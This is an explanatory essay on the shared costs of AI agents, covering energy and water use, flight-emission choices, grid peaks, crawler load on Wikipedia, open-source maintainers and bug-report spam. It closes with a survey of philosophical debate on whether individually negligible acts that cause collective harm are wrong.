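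Personal agents' share must have been tiny in 2025, because Muse and dots did not exist yet. If each of Muse's 2.5 million daily users requested one 150 Wh task a day, those tasks would use roughly 0.14 TWh a year, or 0.03% of the 2025 total. A billion such tasks a day would use about 55 TWh a year, or 11%. At the rate Google reports, cooling for those billion tasks would also evaporate about 160 million litres of water a day.

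These figures are based on the assumptions that errands are as demanding as Hausfather's programming and that efficiency stays the same, both of which probably make the figures too high. Still, the range is wide enough that personal agents could be either a negligible use of data centres or one of the larger ones.

### Whether agents consider emissions unasked

The second account covers the emissions that result from agents' choices. There is very little evidence on whether an agent will consider emissions when a user asks it for a flight to New York and doesn't mention the climate.

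In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave six language models and 100 people in the United States the same four flights to choose from, with each flight's CO2 emissions listed. People chose the least polluting flight, which cost more, 28% of the time. Meta's Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude chose it about half the time. The other four models chose it at most 17% of the time, and two of them, Llama 2 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, never did.

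The researchers collected these answers in 2024 from models that companies have since replaced. Neither the people nor the models were buying a real ticket. In the multiple-choice tasks, the models changed their answers substantially when the researchers listed the options in a different order, so their preference for cleaner flights may partly have come from where those flights appeared on the list.

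A real agent must also find the emissions figures before it can consider them. If it sorts hundreds of flights by price and opens only the first few, it may never compare their emissions, regardless of how it would choose among four flights shown side by side.

*Greener Than Humans?* (2026) estimates that following the recommendations of the greenest models could cut a person's emissions by about 4 to 5 tonnes a year. The saving depends on how the person lives now, since someone who walks everywhere saves nothing by getting an electric car. Giving advice is also different from making a choice on someone's behalf, and a model that recommends trains when asked about the climate might still book a cheap flight when asked for one.

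There is even less evidence on deliveries, returns and heating. An agent that orders shoes in two sizes and sends one pair back adds a journey, and one that heats every room in case its user comes home early burns extra fuel. How often agents do such things is unknown.

### Two flights and a million bookings

Hausfather estimates that a year of his Claude Code use causes about 370 kg of emissions, roughly half as much as an economy-class return flight between San Francisco and New York. That puts the flight at a little over 700 kg of CO2 per passenger. Suppose two airlines offer this trip, and the cheaper one flies older planes that emit about a tenth more, or 70 kg per passenger. This difference is an assumption, and actual differences depend on the aircraft, the route and how full the plane is.

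If agents made a million of these bookings and always chose the cheaper flight, they would cause 70,000 tonnes more CO2 than if they always chose the cleaner one. But many people would have chosen the cheaper flight themselves, so the table also compares the agents' choices with people's.

| How often the chooser takes the cleaner flight | Extra CO2 from a million bookings | Difference from people |
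|---|---|---|
| 0%, like the two models that never did | 70,000 tonnes | +19,600 tonnes |
| 28%, like the people | 50,400 tonnes | – |
| 50%, like Llama 3 and Claude | 35,000 tonnes | −15,400 tonnes |

So delegation could raise or lower emissions by more than 15,000 tonnes, depending on which model makes the bookings.

Running the agents would add very little to this. At 150 Wh per booking and the average emissions of the US grid, a million bookings would cause about 51 tonnes of CO2, less than a thousandth of the 70,000-tonne gap between the flights. In the earlier example of the family buying a pushchair, the agent saved 20 km of driving. In a typical American petrol car, that avoids about 5 kg of CO2, about 100 times the emissions from generating the agent's electricity. But if an agent checks apartment listings all night and finds nothing, its only effect on emissions comes from the electricity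 it used.

The flight calculation assumes that each booking changes how much fuel airlines burn. In the short run, both planes take off anyway, and moving one passenger between them changes their fuel use only slightly. Most of the effect comes later, if airlines respond to demand by adding or cutting flights, though any single booking is unlikely to change that decision.

### Why carbon outlasts the people who emit it

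Oceans and plants absorb some of the CO2 that people emit, but much of it stays in the air for centuries, so a flight in 2026 adds to the heat that people will face in 2100. Warming depends on the total amount that has built up, rather than on how much people emit in a given year. Halving the world's emissions would slow the growth of that total but not stop it.

In 2021, the economist Daniel Bressler estimated how many deaths an additional tonne of carbon dioxide causes. He added deaths from heat and cold to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and climate. SciTechDaily reports his central estimate as 0.000226 deaths this century for each tonne emitted in 2020. At that rate, the lifetime emissions of 3.5 average Americans (4,434 tonnes) cause one death.

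This estimate implies that the 70,000 tonnes from the flights would cause about 16 deaths by 2100. Four or five of those deaths would come from the 19,600 tonnes that delegation adds when agents never choose the cleaner flight. Each booking of the dirtier flight has about a 1 in 63,000 chance of causing a death.

These numbers are much less certain than they look. Bressler's abstract, reproduced in Earth Notes' *General Bibliography*, gives a range from 0.000678 deaths per tonne down to minus 0.000171. For the 70,000 tonnes, the range is from 47 additional deaths to 12 fewer. Deaths could fall if warmer winters save more lives than hotter summers take. But the estimate may also be too low. Bressler leaves out deaths from causes such as infectious disease and war, and says that his estimate could be "a vast underestimate". He also counts deaths only until 2100, although the CO2 will still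 be warming the planet after that.

The central estimate assumes that emissions keep rising and that the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100. If the world stopped emitting CO2 by 2050, warming would reach 2.4°C and there would be 74 million fewer deaths this century, according to Columbia University's State of the Planet. An extra tonne of CO2 does less harm in a cooler world, because in Bressler's model each further degree of warming causes more deaths than the last. The number of deaths caused by a flight today therefore depends partly on what everyone else emits for the rest of the century.

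Estimates also differ in how far they expect people to adapt, for example by installing air conditioning. The Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* projects that adaptation will cut the death rate from warming from 104 per 100,000 people to about 74. It adds the equivalent of 11 deaths per 100,000 for the cost of adapting, and puts the cost of deaths from another tonne at $36.60. Bressler's model is far less optimistic. According to State of the Planet, including deaths added $221 to the model's total cost of a tonne, raising it from $37 to $258.

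Each model's result also depends on assumptions about how much money a death counts for and how much less a death in 2090 matters than one today, so that gap doesn't mean that one model predicts six times as many deaths as the other. In *Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, Bressler and Geoffrey Heal therefore recommend reporting the number of deaths before converting it into money, so that readers can see which part of the result comes from the climate model and which from a moral judgement.

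### When the law fixes the total

An extra flight may cause no extra emissions if the law limits the total. Suppose a government issues permits for 100 tonnes of CO2, and companies must hold one permit for each tonne they emit. If agents' bookings lead airlines to emit 5 more tonnes, the airlines have to buy 5 permits from someone else, such as a power company, which must then emit 5 tonnes less. Other buyers pay more for their permits, but total emissions stay at 100 tonnes.

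By the same reasoning, choosing a cleaner flight doesn't help either, because it frees permits for someone else to use. Under a binding cap, an agent that took care over emissions would change who pollutes but not the total amount of pollution.

This objection is strongest in the European Union, which caps emissions from power stations, much of industry and flights within Europe. Even there, an extra flight can raise total emissions. The EU cancels some permits when too many go unused, and the flight may use one that would have been cancelled. The cap also excludes most long-haul flights and the contrails from planes, which warm the planet too. Hausfather notes that contrails and similar effects would probably add at least 50% to a flight's impact. No such cap covers flights between San Francisco and New York, so the objection doesn't apply to the million bookings above.

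### When every car charges at once

The harm from using electricity also depends on when people use it. Power companies must build enough power stations and cables for the busiest moment, and everyone who pays an electricity bill shares the cost. To spread demand, many companies charge less at night, and electric car drivers can set their chargers to start when the cheap hours begin.

In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested this in a field experiment in Alberta, Canada. One group of drivers earned an extra 3.5 cents for every kWh they charged at home during off-peak hours. These drivers moved their charging to those hours, but so many charged at the same time that they created new and larger peaks, which the researchers call "shadow peaks". These peaks overloaded local equipment more often and would force the company to upgrade it sooner.

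For example, suppose ten households share a transformer, the device that supplies their street with power at a safe voltage. Each household has an electric car that needs two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts (kW). If they spread their charging evenly over ten hours, two cars charge at any one time and draw 14 kW. If all ten chargers start when the cheap rate begins at 10 p.m., they draw 70 kW. Both patterns use 140 kilowatt-hours in total, but the second would overload a transformer that can carry 50 kW.

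Responding to the same price is enough to cause this peak, so running the chargers on different AI models would not prevent it. The experiment did not cover thermostats, but agents that control heating could create a similar peak if they all warmed their users' homes just before the price of electricity rose.

The IEA reports that the power drawn by an AI data centre repeatedly rises or falls by more than half of its capacity within a second, and operators are installing batteries to smooth out these swings.

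In another group in the Alberta experiment, a central system decided when each car would charge. According to an earlier version of the paper, this solved the coordination problem and reduced the transformer capacity the cars needed. Choosing at random would help here too. If each of the ten chargers picked one of five two-hour slots at random, the busiest slot would usually have three or four cars, drawing at most 28 kW. But a driver gains nothing from a later slot, because electricity costs the same at ten in the evening as at four in the morning.

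## Which shared services are agents already straining?

Reading Wikipedia, downloading free software and applying for a job are all free. Hosts could afford this partly because using these services took people time, which limited how much they were used, and agents now save people that time. Several free services are under strain. Companies collecting training data cause much of it, and agents running errands appear to cause far less.

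### Who is downloading Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation is the charity that runs Wikipedia and its sister sites. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the total bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from these sites had grown by 50% since January 2024. Most of the growth came from bots, or automated programs, that collect material to train AI models.

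A bot's visit tends to use more of Wikimedia's resources than a person's. When many people read the same article, Wikimedia keeps a copy in a data centre near them and serves it from there. A request for a rarely read article has to travel to a main data centre, which uses more resources. People mostly read popular pages, while crawlers, the bots that work through whole sites, also open obscure ones.

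Mueller and colleagues found that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive requests, though they don't give the cost of a single request. The percentages suggest that a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's.

The extra bot traffic also leaves less room for surges. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page got 2.8 million views in a day, which Wikimedia could handle. But many people played a 90-minute video of one of his debates, which doubled normal network traffic. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. People caused that surge, but bots had already used part of the spare capacity.

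The strain falls on Wikimedia's engineers and donors. *Mining the commons* argues that people who make small donations to Wikipedia are unknowingly subsidising commercial AI training. Wikimedia may have made the problem worse. A Wikipedia editor commenting on Mueller and colleagues' article pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted them all had to request them one by one. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that Wikimedia does offer in bulk.

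A company that copies millions of Wikimedia's files to train a model imposes a large cost through a single decision, and Wikimedia can ask it to pay. Millions of users each asking an agent to look something up create a different problem.

### How many requests serve a user

Cloudflare, an internet company with more than a fifth of the web behind its network, sorts AI crawlers by the purpose their operators declare. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives the share for each purpose from July to September of each year.

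| Declared purpose | Share of AI crawler requests, 2025 | Share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI models | 40.8% | 47.6% |
| Several purposes at once | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Search | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| Fetching a page for a user | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Not declared | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The share of requests made for a user doubled in a year but was still under 4%. It also fluctuated, reaching 4.8% in August 2026 and falling to 3.1% in September, according to provisional figures. Cloudflare relabelled the data twice in three months, which considerably changed the figures for training and search but not those for user requests.

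The true share is probably higher. Some crawlers that serve several purposes also fetch pages for users, and the search category includes pages that an AI system opens to answer a question. An agent that operates an ordinary web browser may not identify itself as an agent. But the user category also includes pages fetched because someone pasted a link into a chatbot and asked for a summary, which barely counts as an agent running an errand.

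These requests have followed people's daily routines. Cloudflare found that OpenAI's ChatGPT-User bot made nearly three quarters of them in July 2025, and that its activity followed a clear daily cycle. Agents that watch apartment listings all night would flatten that cycle.

Identified AI assistants make up a tiny share of web traffic. *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) reports that they made 3.35% of requests from verified bots, whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed, and that bots of every kind made 35.5% of all web requests in the same quarter. Even if every bot were verified, identified AI assistants would account for only about 1.2% of all requests.

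Some widely quoted figures sound much more alarming, but they count all non-human traffic, most of which has nothing to do with agents. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear on Cloudflare's blog, says that "agent traffic" crossed a historic threshold in 2026, with more than half of internet traffic now non-human. PPC Land reports Cloudflare's 2025 figures for web page requests, which leave out images and other files. Bots unrelated to AI made 47.9% of these requests, people 43.5%, Google's crawler 4.5% and AI bots 4.2%. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking bots and charging them, so it benefits when website owners worry about them.

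*Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* describes data from the security company Human Security showing that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025. Traffic from agents grew very fast but remained a tiny percentage of the total. More than 95% of the AI-driven traffic went to shops, streaming and media companies, and travel and hospitality sites. Human Security can count only its own customers' traffic, but agents running errands would be expected to visit shops and travel sites.

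Errands may use more of a host's resources per request than questions do. A stored copy of an encyclopedia article works for most readers, but an agent looking for a restaurant table freed by a cancellation needs current availability. Wikimedia has this problem during major news events, when editors keep changing an article and each edit makes the stored copies outdated.

### Visits that no longer happen

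Agents can also harm a free site by keeping people away from it. Between March and August 2025, people viewed 8% fewer Wikipedia pages than a year earlier, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Wikipedia blamed social media as well as AI, and much of the AI involved was in search engines that summarise an article above the link to it.

Wikipedia recruits its donors and editors from its readers. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that about 1.5 billion people read its sites each month, of whom 0.51% donate and 0.02% edit. So when one reader gets an answer elsewhere, Wikipedia loses about a 1 in 200 chance of a donor. If 8% of readers left and the rest donated and edited at the same rates, Wikipedia would lose about 600,000 donors and 22,000 editors. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people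 who only want one fact are less likely to donate or edit.

Other websites depend on visitors for advertising and sales. Cloudflare compares how many pages a company's crawlers read with how many visitors the company sends back. In the third quarter of 2026, Google read 4.9 pages for each visitor it sent, OpenAI 309 and Anthropic 988, according to TechnologyChecker. These ratios include training crawls, so they overstate what a site loses when an agent reads a page for its user. They also change quickly. In one quarter, Anthropic's ratio fell from 5,143 to 988, and that of Perplexity, an AI search company, rose from 153 to 1,083.

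### Free software that nobody visits

Open-source software is code that anyone can use and change for free. Its maintainers, the people who look after it, often earn something from it indirectly. A programmer who reads the instructions or reports a bug may later hire the maintainer, recommend her work or buy a paid version. A programmer who uses an AI coding agent may never learn which free packages went into a project.

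This has happened to Tailwind, a popular free toolkit for designing web pages. Its creator says that visits to its documentation have dropped about 40% since early 2023, although more people use the toolkit than ever, and that revenue is down by close to 80%. Revenue fell twice as far as visits, so the drop in visits may not explain all of the loss. Some customers may now get from an AI model what they used to buy.

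Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, cite this case and build an economic model of what could follow. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in plain words and letting an AI agent write it.) In the model, a developer pays to build a package, finds out how good it is, and then decides whether to share it, which means documenting and maintaining it for others. Her reward comes only from users who deal with the package directly:

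reward per user = original reward × (1 − share of users who work through AI)

If 70% of users work through AI, the reward falls by 70%. AI also cuts costs for developers, who build new software partly from existing packages, but only by about 12%. Koren and colleagues calculate that the reward could fall by at most 11% before fewer developers started new projects.

With the paper's preferred values, the model also implies that users end up about 36% worse off than before AI. AI makes any given package 49% more useful to the average user. But developers share 70% fewer packages, so people are less likely to find one that suits them, which cuts the benefit by about 55%. The average quality of the packages also falls by about 5%. Together, these effects leave users with about 64% of the benefit they had before (1.49 × 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 0.64). Yet no user would gain by returning to reading documentation,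 because they would give up the convenience and make almost no difference to how many packages developers share.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that maintainers earn only from direct users. Koren and colleagues calculate that the number of new projects would not fall if at least 84% of maintainers' income came from sources that AI does not affect. They cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open-source software, mostly through their employees' work. A package that a company pays its staff to maintain may lose very little. Koren and colleagues also took their estimate of how easily users switch between packages from a study of video games, because no direct estimate exists for open-source software. If professional developers use AI but everyone else still uses packages directly, their model predicts more projects, better software and happier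 users.

### Reports, grant applications and job applications

Maintainers also have to read the reports people send them. The volunteers who maintain curl, a free data-transfer program that many other products rely on, invite anyone to report security flaws. Koren and colleagues cite the curl maintainer's estimate that 20% of the reports in 2025 were AI-generated "slop" describing flaws that did not exist.

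A volunteer can't ignore a plausible report, because a real flaw could put many people at risk. Suppose two reports arrive each week and three volunteers each spend an hour on every one. Together they would spend about 60 hours a year on false reports, each of which took its sender a few minutes. Some senders want a reward and don't care whether the flaw is real, which makes them closer to spammers than to ordinary users. Others may believe what a chatbot has told them. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports, so researchers who find real flaws lost the money too.

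Reviewers of research proposals have a similar problem. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, announced that it would accept no more than six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. One had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency was concerned about researchers using AI to produce applications in bulk. Few researchers had ever submitted more than six a year, so the limit doesn't affect most of them, but it also prevents the occasional researcher who writes seven good proposals herself from submitting them all.

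Job applications have also increased, though the reason is less clear. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that people were submitting about 11,000 applications a minute on LinkedIn, over 45% more than a year earlier. AI tools contributed to the increase, but people also apply for more jobs when work is hard to find, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed. Employers can use software to sort the applications, which saves time but makes it more likely that no person reads a carefully written letter.

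### When expertise is the shared resource

When a programmer asks a question in public, the answer can help thousands of people who later search for the same thing. If she asks a chatbot instead, only she sees the answer. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The study found that access to ChatGPT reduced activity there by about 25% within six months, compared with similar platforms whose users had limited access to it. The loss of useful knowledge may be smaller than 25%, because some of the missing questions had probably already been answered on the site.

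Some researchers worry about a slower loss, in which people who rely on AI become less able to check it. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, develops a theory of how this could happen but does not measure it. Each person in the model has a stock of skill, meaning what she can work out without AI, which changes over time:

skill next year = skill this year − what fades + what she learns by working unaided + what she gains from deliberate practice

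As an invented example, suppose skill fades by 10% a year, and someone who does all her own reasoning gains 10 units a year and does no extra practice. Her skill settles at 100, where gains and losses balance. If she lets AI do half of her reasoning, she gains only 5 units a year, and her skill settles at 50. In Meng's model, AI multiplies a person's skill. If it multiplies hers by 1.6, her output rises from 100 to 160 at first but ends up at 80.

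That loss is her own, but other people also depend on her ability to catch mistakes. Meng assumes that AI errors spread further when fewer people can detect them, and that AI systems get worse as more AI-written text enters their training data. One person's reliance on AI hardly affects either problem, so she has no reason to consider them when deciding how much to use it. Competition also pushes people to use AI, because anyone who works without it falls behind colleagues who use it. People in the model judge the danger by how often they see AI fail, so a long period without failures encourages them to rely on it more, even as the risk of a serious failure grows.

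The model's conclusions depend on these assumptions, and at least one looks doubtful so far. AI systems have improved rapidly since 2023, even though AI-written text has spread across the web. Meng cites an experiment in which consultants using AI did worse than those without it on a problem beyond the AI's abilities, but the experiment measured performance on one occasion, not loss of skill over several years. The model also allows for harmless uses, since a person who uses AI only as a tutor or to check her own reasoning keeps learning.

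Trivedi and colleagues describe a similar process in hospitals, also without measurements. In their scenario, young radiologists learn to read scans that an AI system has already marked, while experienced ones get out of practice. Doctors then approve the system's suggestions, and the system learns from their approval. If the system missed something on a patient's scan, the doctor would be less likely to notice it.

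### What the defences cost people

Hosts don't have to accept every request. Wikimedia's Enterprise service is free for occasional use, but Wikimedia charges for heavy use, according to heise online's *Wikipedia becomes fee-based for AI bots*. *Mining the commons* reports that Wikimedia has also pursued licensing deals with AI companies to recover its server costs.

These measures work best against large companies. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) notes that lawsuits are not a practical option for smaller open-source projects, which often can't afford them. Weiss and colleagues report that publishers have signed more than 50 agreements with AI companies since 2023, but they think licensing is unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost.

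Defences can also affect people who did nothing to cause the problem. In March 2026, Wikimedia announced limits on how fast programs could request data from it, with the lowest limits for programs that don't identify themselves. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) reports that about a third of such requests came from unidentified programs. Wikimedia exempted many of the tools that volunteers use to maintain its sites, but warned that some of the busiest might still reach the limits. Petrillo and Müller explain in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that any bot can pretend to be another, so measures against the worst offenders can affect everyone who reuses Wikimedia's content.

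In an earlier rule, from April 2025, Wikimedia asked bots to download media files at no more than 25 megabits per second. That is fast enough for almost any single user but slow for copying the entire collection. Wikimedia promises that anyone may make such a copy and start a rival site, which protects volunteers if they fall out with the Foundation. The collection held 144 million files. Even if they averaged only one megabyte each, copying them at that speed would take nearly 18 months, though Wikimedia said it would allow exceptions.

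When a website blocks an AI answer bot, the person who asked the question has to visit the site herself or do without the information. SEOmator's *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (2026) finds that websites almost always let Google's crawler in but refuse AI companies' training and answer bots far more often. A site that can't tell answer bots from training crawlers may block a user's agent because of what a training crawler did.

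Some bots avoid these blocks by posing as people. *Computing* reports that a surge of apparent readers from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots. As bots become harder to distinguish from people, sites have to require more of their real visitors, such as logging in or solving a puzzle. If Wikimedia required each of its 1.5 billion monthly readers to complete one five-second check a month, the checks would take readers a total of about two million hours a month.

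## Is a decision wrong if its own effect is negligible?

When an agent opens one more Wikipedia page for its user, the added load is too small for anyone at Wikimedia to detect. The same is true of every other request, but together the requests strain the site. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem. An individual act seems to make no difference to a harm that many such acts cause together, so nobody seems to have a reason to act otherwise. Philosophers were debating the problem long before AI agents existed, and their standard examples involve torture, thirst and buying chicken.

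### The torturers and the water cart

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known examples in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, a thousand torturers used to have one victim each. Each torturer turned the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times, and although no single turn made a noticeable difference, the victim ended up in agony. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

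The other example is about helping. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* uses a version in which ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the men. One pint gives each man about one extra drop, too little for him to feel. But if everyone keeps their pint for that reason, the men get no water.

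Parfit thought anyone who excuses the torturers has made a mistake in "moral mathematics". One such mistake is to ignore an effect on other people because it is tiny. Another is to judge an act only by its own effects. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. If either had held his fire, the man would still have died, so neither made him worse off. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

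### Parfit changes his mind

Four years later, in the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew this conclusion and wrote that the mistake had been his own. He now held that we can always judge an act by its own consequences, as long as we count all of them and allow for what the person knew.

He explained the second condition with the example of a flooded mine. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. That is five lives for each of the first two gates and nine for the third. Closing the third gate is therefore right, even though closing one of the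 others would have saved all ten.

Parfit could then condemn each gunman separately. If neither knew about the other, each had reason to believe his own shot would kill. If they planned it together, each did wrong when he agreed to the plan, because his agreement made it likely that the other would shoot.

In the cases of the torturers and the water, Parfit added up each act's effects on everyone. A pint poured into the cart relieves as much thirst in total as a pint carried to one man. He called two such cases a Glover pair, after the philosopher Jonathan Glover, and recommended imagining the concentrated version whenever an act has tiny effects on many people. In the example of the two roads, a driver who joins 7,500 others on the narrow road saves himself 15 minutes and delays each of them by 0.36 seconds. In the concentrated version, he saves 15 minutes by making one stranger wait 45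 minutes.

Parfit also argued that appealing to the group adds nothing. Suppose a torturer finds the machines already running at half power. Pressing his button will have the same effect on the victims whether his colleagues or a bolt of lightning set the machines running. Similarly, if the water cart is already full, someone who adds another pint only makes it overflow. He has not helped, even though he did what the others did. We can only decide who belongs to the group that helped by asking what each person's act did. Parfit still thought it useful to picture the group, because people find it hard to take tiny effects seriously.

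### One purchase in twenty-five

Many harms increase in steps, so most individual acts add nothing to them. The philosophers Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan each used the example of buying chicken from factory farms to explain why such acts can still be wrong.

Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens after every 25th sale. Of every 25 purchases, 24 change nothing and one brings in 25 chickens. A shopper who doesn't know how many people have bought before her has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order:

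expected extra chickens = 1/25 × 25 = 1

Kagan pointed out that the shopper doesn't need to know the size of the order. If it takes 10,000 sales to trigger an order for 10,000 chickens, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering it, so her purchase still adds one chicken on average. Norcross supposed that farms would raise 250,000 fewer chickens a year for every 10,000 people who stopped eating them. Each person who stops then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 chickens a year, which averages 25, the number he assumes one person eats.

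Allan Gibbard made a more general argument in 1971. The total effect of many acts is the sum of what each act adds to those before it, so if the total is terrible, at least some of those additions must be bad. Richard Yetter Chappell, who also defends the expected-value answer, warns against rounding very small effects or chances down to zero.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that books flights. If an airline adds a 200-seat flight for every 200 extra bookings, one booking has a 1 in 200 chance of adding a whole flight, so the booking's expected emissions are one passenger's share of that flight's emissions.

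### When the warehouse has plenty to spare

The chicken argument assumes that the shopper is as likely to be at the trigger point as anywhere else. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) objects that we often know this is false, and gives the example of Richard, who sells paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour, who burns them. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next.

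One more sale therefore matters only if it is the 18,001st, and then it adds 5,000 T-shirts. For a purchase to add one T-shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the 18,001st. But sales have stayed at or below 16,000 for years, so the real chance is far smaller. If it were 1 in 50 million, a purchase would add only 0.0001 T-shirts on average.

Budolfson argues that real supply chains have similar buffers. Shops sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, and ranchers feed their cattle less in bad years. Even small buffers, if they are reliable, make it very unlikely that one purchase will change how many animals farmers raise. The expected harm could then be smaller than the pleasure of the meal, in which case someone who judges acts by their consequences would have to approve of the purchase.

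He makes the same claim about electricity, arguing that switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much power stations produce. This example is weaker because power grids store little energy, so using less means generating less, even if no grid operator could detect the effect of one lamp.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them. If it takes twice as many purchases to change production, the change will tend to be about twice as large. He adds that effects too small to matter this year can matter later. Lower profits leave ranchers with less to spend on cattle, and some may switch to raising sheep for wool.

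Hedden mainly argues that Budolfson's readers know far more about Richard's business than anyone knows about the chicken industry. Shoppers don't know how many chickens people will buy or where the thresholds are, and he doubts that experts could work it out either. He also notes that a purchase can be hard to justify even if its expected effect is less than one chicken. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, adding 0.01 chickens on average is enough.

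Budolfson is right that arithmetic alone can't show that one purchase has the same expected effect as the average purchase, and Hedden accepts this. Hedden's argument is stronger when nobody can tell how close the threshold is, and Budolfson's is stronger when people have good data on how far away it is, as voters do when polls show a candidate far ahead. But Hedden observes that in cases of the second kind, we often don't think the act is wrong anyway. For example, a website that can handle 10,000 requests a minute and has never received more than 4,000 is in Richard's position, and it is hard to see what is wrong with sending it one more request.

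Better information also changes who has a reason to hold back. Suppose an agent could see how busy a website was before sending a request. It would usually learn that its request was harmless, but in rare cases it would learn that one more request would crash the site. It would then have a much stronger reason to wait than an agent without that information.

### Pain that rises too slowly to notice

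The expected-value answer works only if at least one act makes things worse. In the case of the torturers, no single act seems to, since nobody can feel the difference between one setting and the next. Kagan replied that if we asked the victim after every press whether he was in pain, he would say no at first and yes at the end. His answer must change at some point, so at least one press must feel different from the one before.

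Nefsky rejected this in a 2011 reply, arguing that the victim's answer may change even though his feeling has not, because other things can affect what he reports. Spiekermann agrees in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (2014) and compares the case to a row of colours from green to orange, each of which looks exactly like its neighbours. Someone walking along the row will at some point call a shade orange without having seen a difference between any two neighbours.

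Hedden defends the conclusion differently. If each setting from 1 to 1,000 were exactly as painful as the one before it, setting 1,000 would be exactly as painful as setting 0. That is false, so at least one step must increase the pain, whether or not the victim can tell. To show that undetected differences matter, he imagines an animal that feels pain but can't compare one pain with another. Its severe pain would still be worse than its mild pain.

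The two sides disagree about whether a harm must make a difference that someone can feel. Spiekermann is willing to say it does and looks for another way to condemn the torturers. The dispute matters less for most of the harms agents cause. Parfit noted that the objection doesn't arise when a harm is merely trivial, such as a small loss of money or time, because a person can lose a cent without feeling anything.

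Hedden concedes that Kagan's approach fails for some harms. Sometimes neither of two outcomes is better, yet they aren't equally good. For example, a philosophy job may be neither better nor worse than a job in journalism, and paying the philosopher an extra $100 may not make the philosophy job better. If outcomes can be related like this, many steps could lead from a good outcome to a terrible one without any step making things worse. Hedden suggests that climate change may be such a case, because a little more warming harms some people and helps others, and there may be no exact way to weigh the two.

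Uncertainty about what others will do can still give each person a reason to hold back. Take four torturers, one of whom has no idea how many of the other three will press their buttons. The total number of presses is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 if he doesn't press, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 if he does. Totals of 1, 2 and 3 have the same chance either way, so pressing only replaces a 1 in 4 chance of no presses with a 1 in 4 chance of four. Four presses are clearly worse than none, so he shouldn't press. The argument is weaker if he has a good idea of what the others will do, and it relies on a theory of choice that some philosophers reject.

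### Taking part and pulling one's weight

Some philosophers accept that a single act may make no difference but look for another reason not to do it. Christopher Kutz argues that people who intend to do their part in a joint project share responsibility for its results. If two friends have a picnic and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed, the other may also owe the gardener an apology.

This view fits the torturers better than it fits people who use AI agents. As Nefsky reports, Kutz recognises that many harms have no joint project behind them. Drivers don't set out to pollute together, and users who send agents to search for apartments don't set out to overload a website. Nefsky also doubts that the picnic example supports the view, because the friend who was fetching drinks may owe an apology but did nothing wrong.

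Garrett Cullity appeals to fairness instead. If a group ought to relieve the men's thirst, it is unfair for one person to keep his pint while others give theirs up. But Cullity accepts that this unfairness arises only once others have begun to contribute, so it can't explain why anyone should go first. Nefsky adds a second objection, using the example of a man so weak that his pushing does nothing to help get a car up a hill. She argues that pushing can't be his fair share of the work because it isn't any share of the work. Likewise, if one pint does nothing for the men, giving it up isn't a share of helping them.

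A newer proposal by Wieland and van Oeveren is that you take part in a harm by adding to whatever causes it, such as the carbon in the air or the load on a website. This requires neither a joint project nor a sense of fairness, and it would cover users of agents, whatever they intend. But Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that adding to the cause seems to matter only because we assume it might affect the outcome.

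She thinks such accounts generally face a dilemma. If adding a pint counts as taking part because it helps, we still need to know how it helps. If it counts because it shows concern for the men, holding up a supportive banner would count too, even though it wouldn't relieve their thirst.

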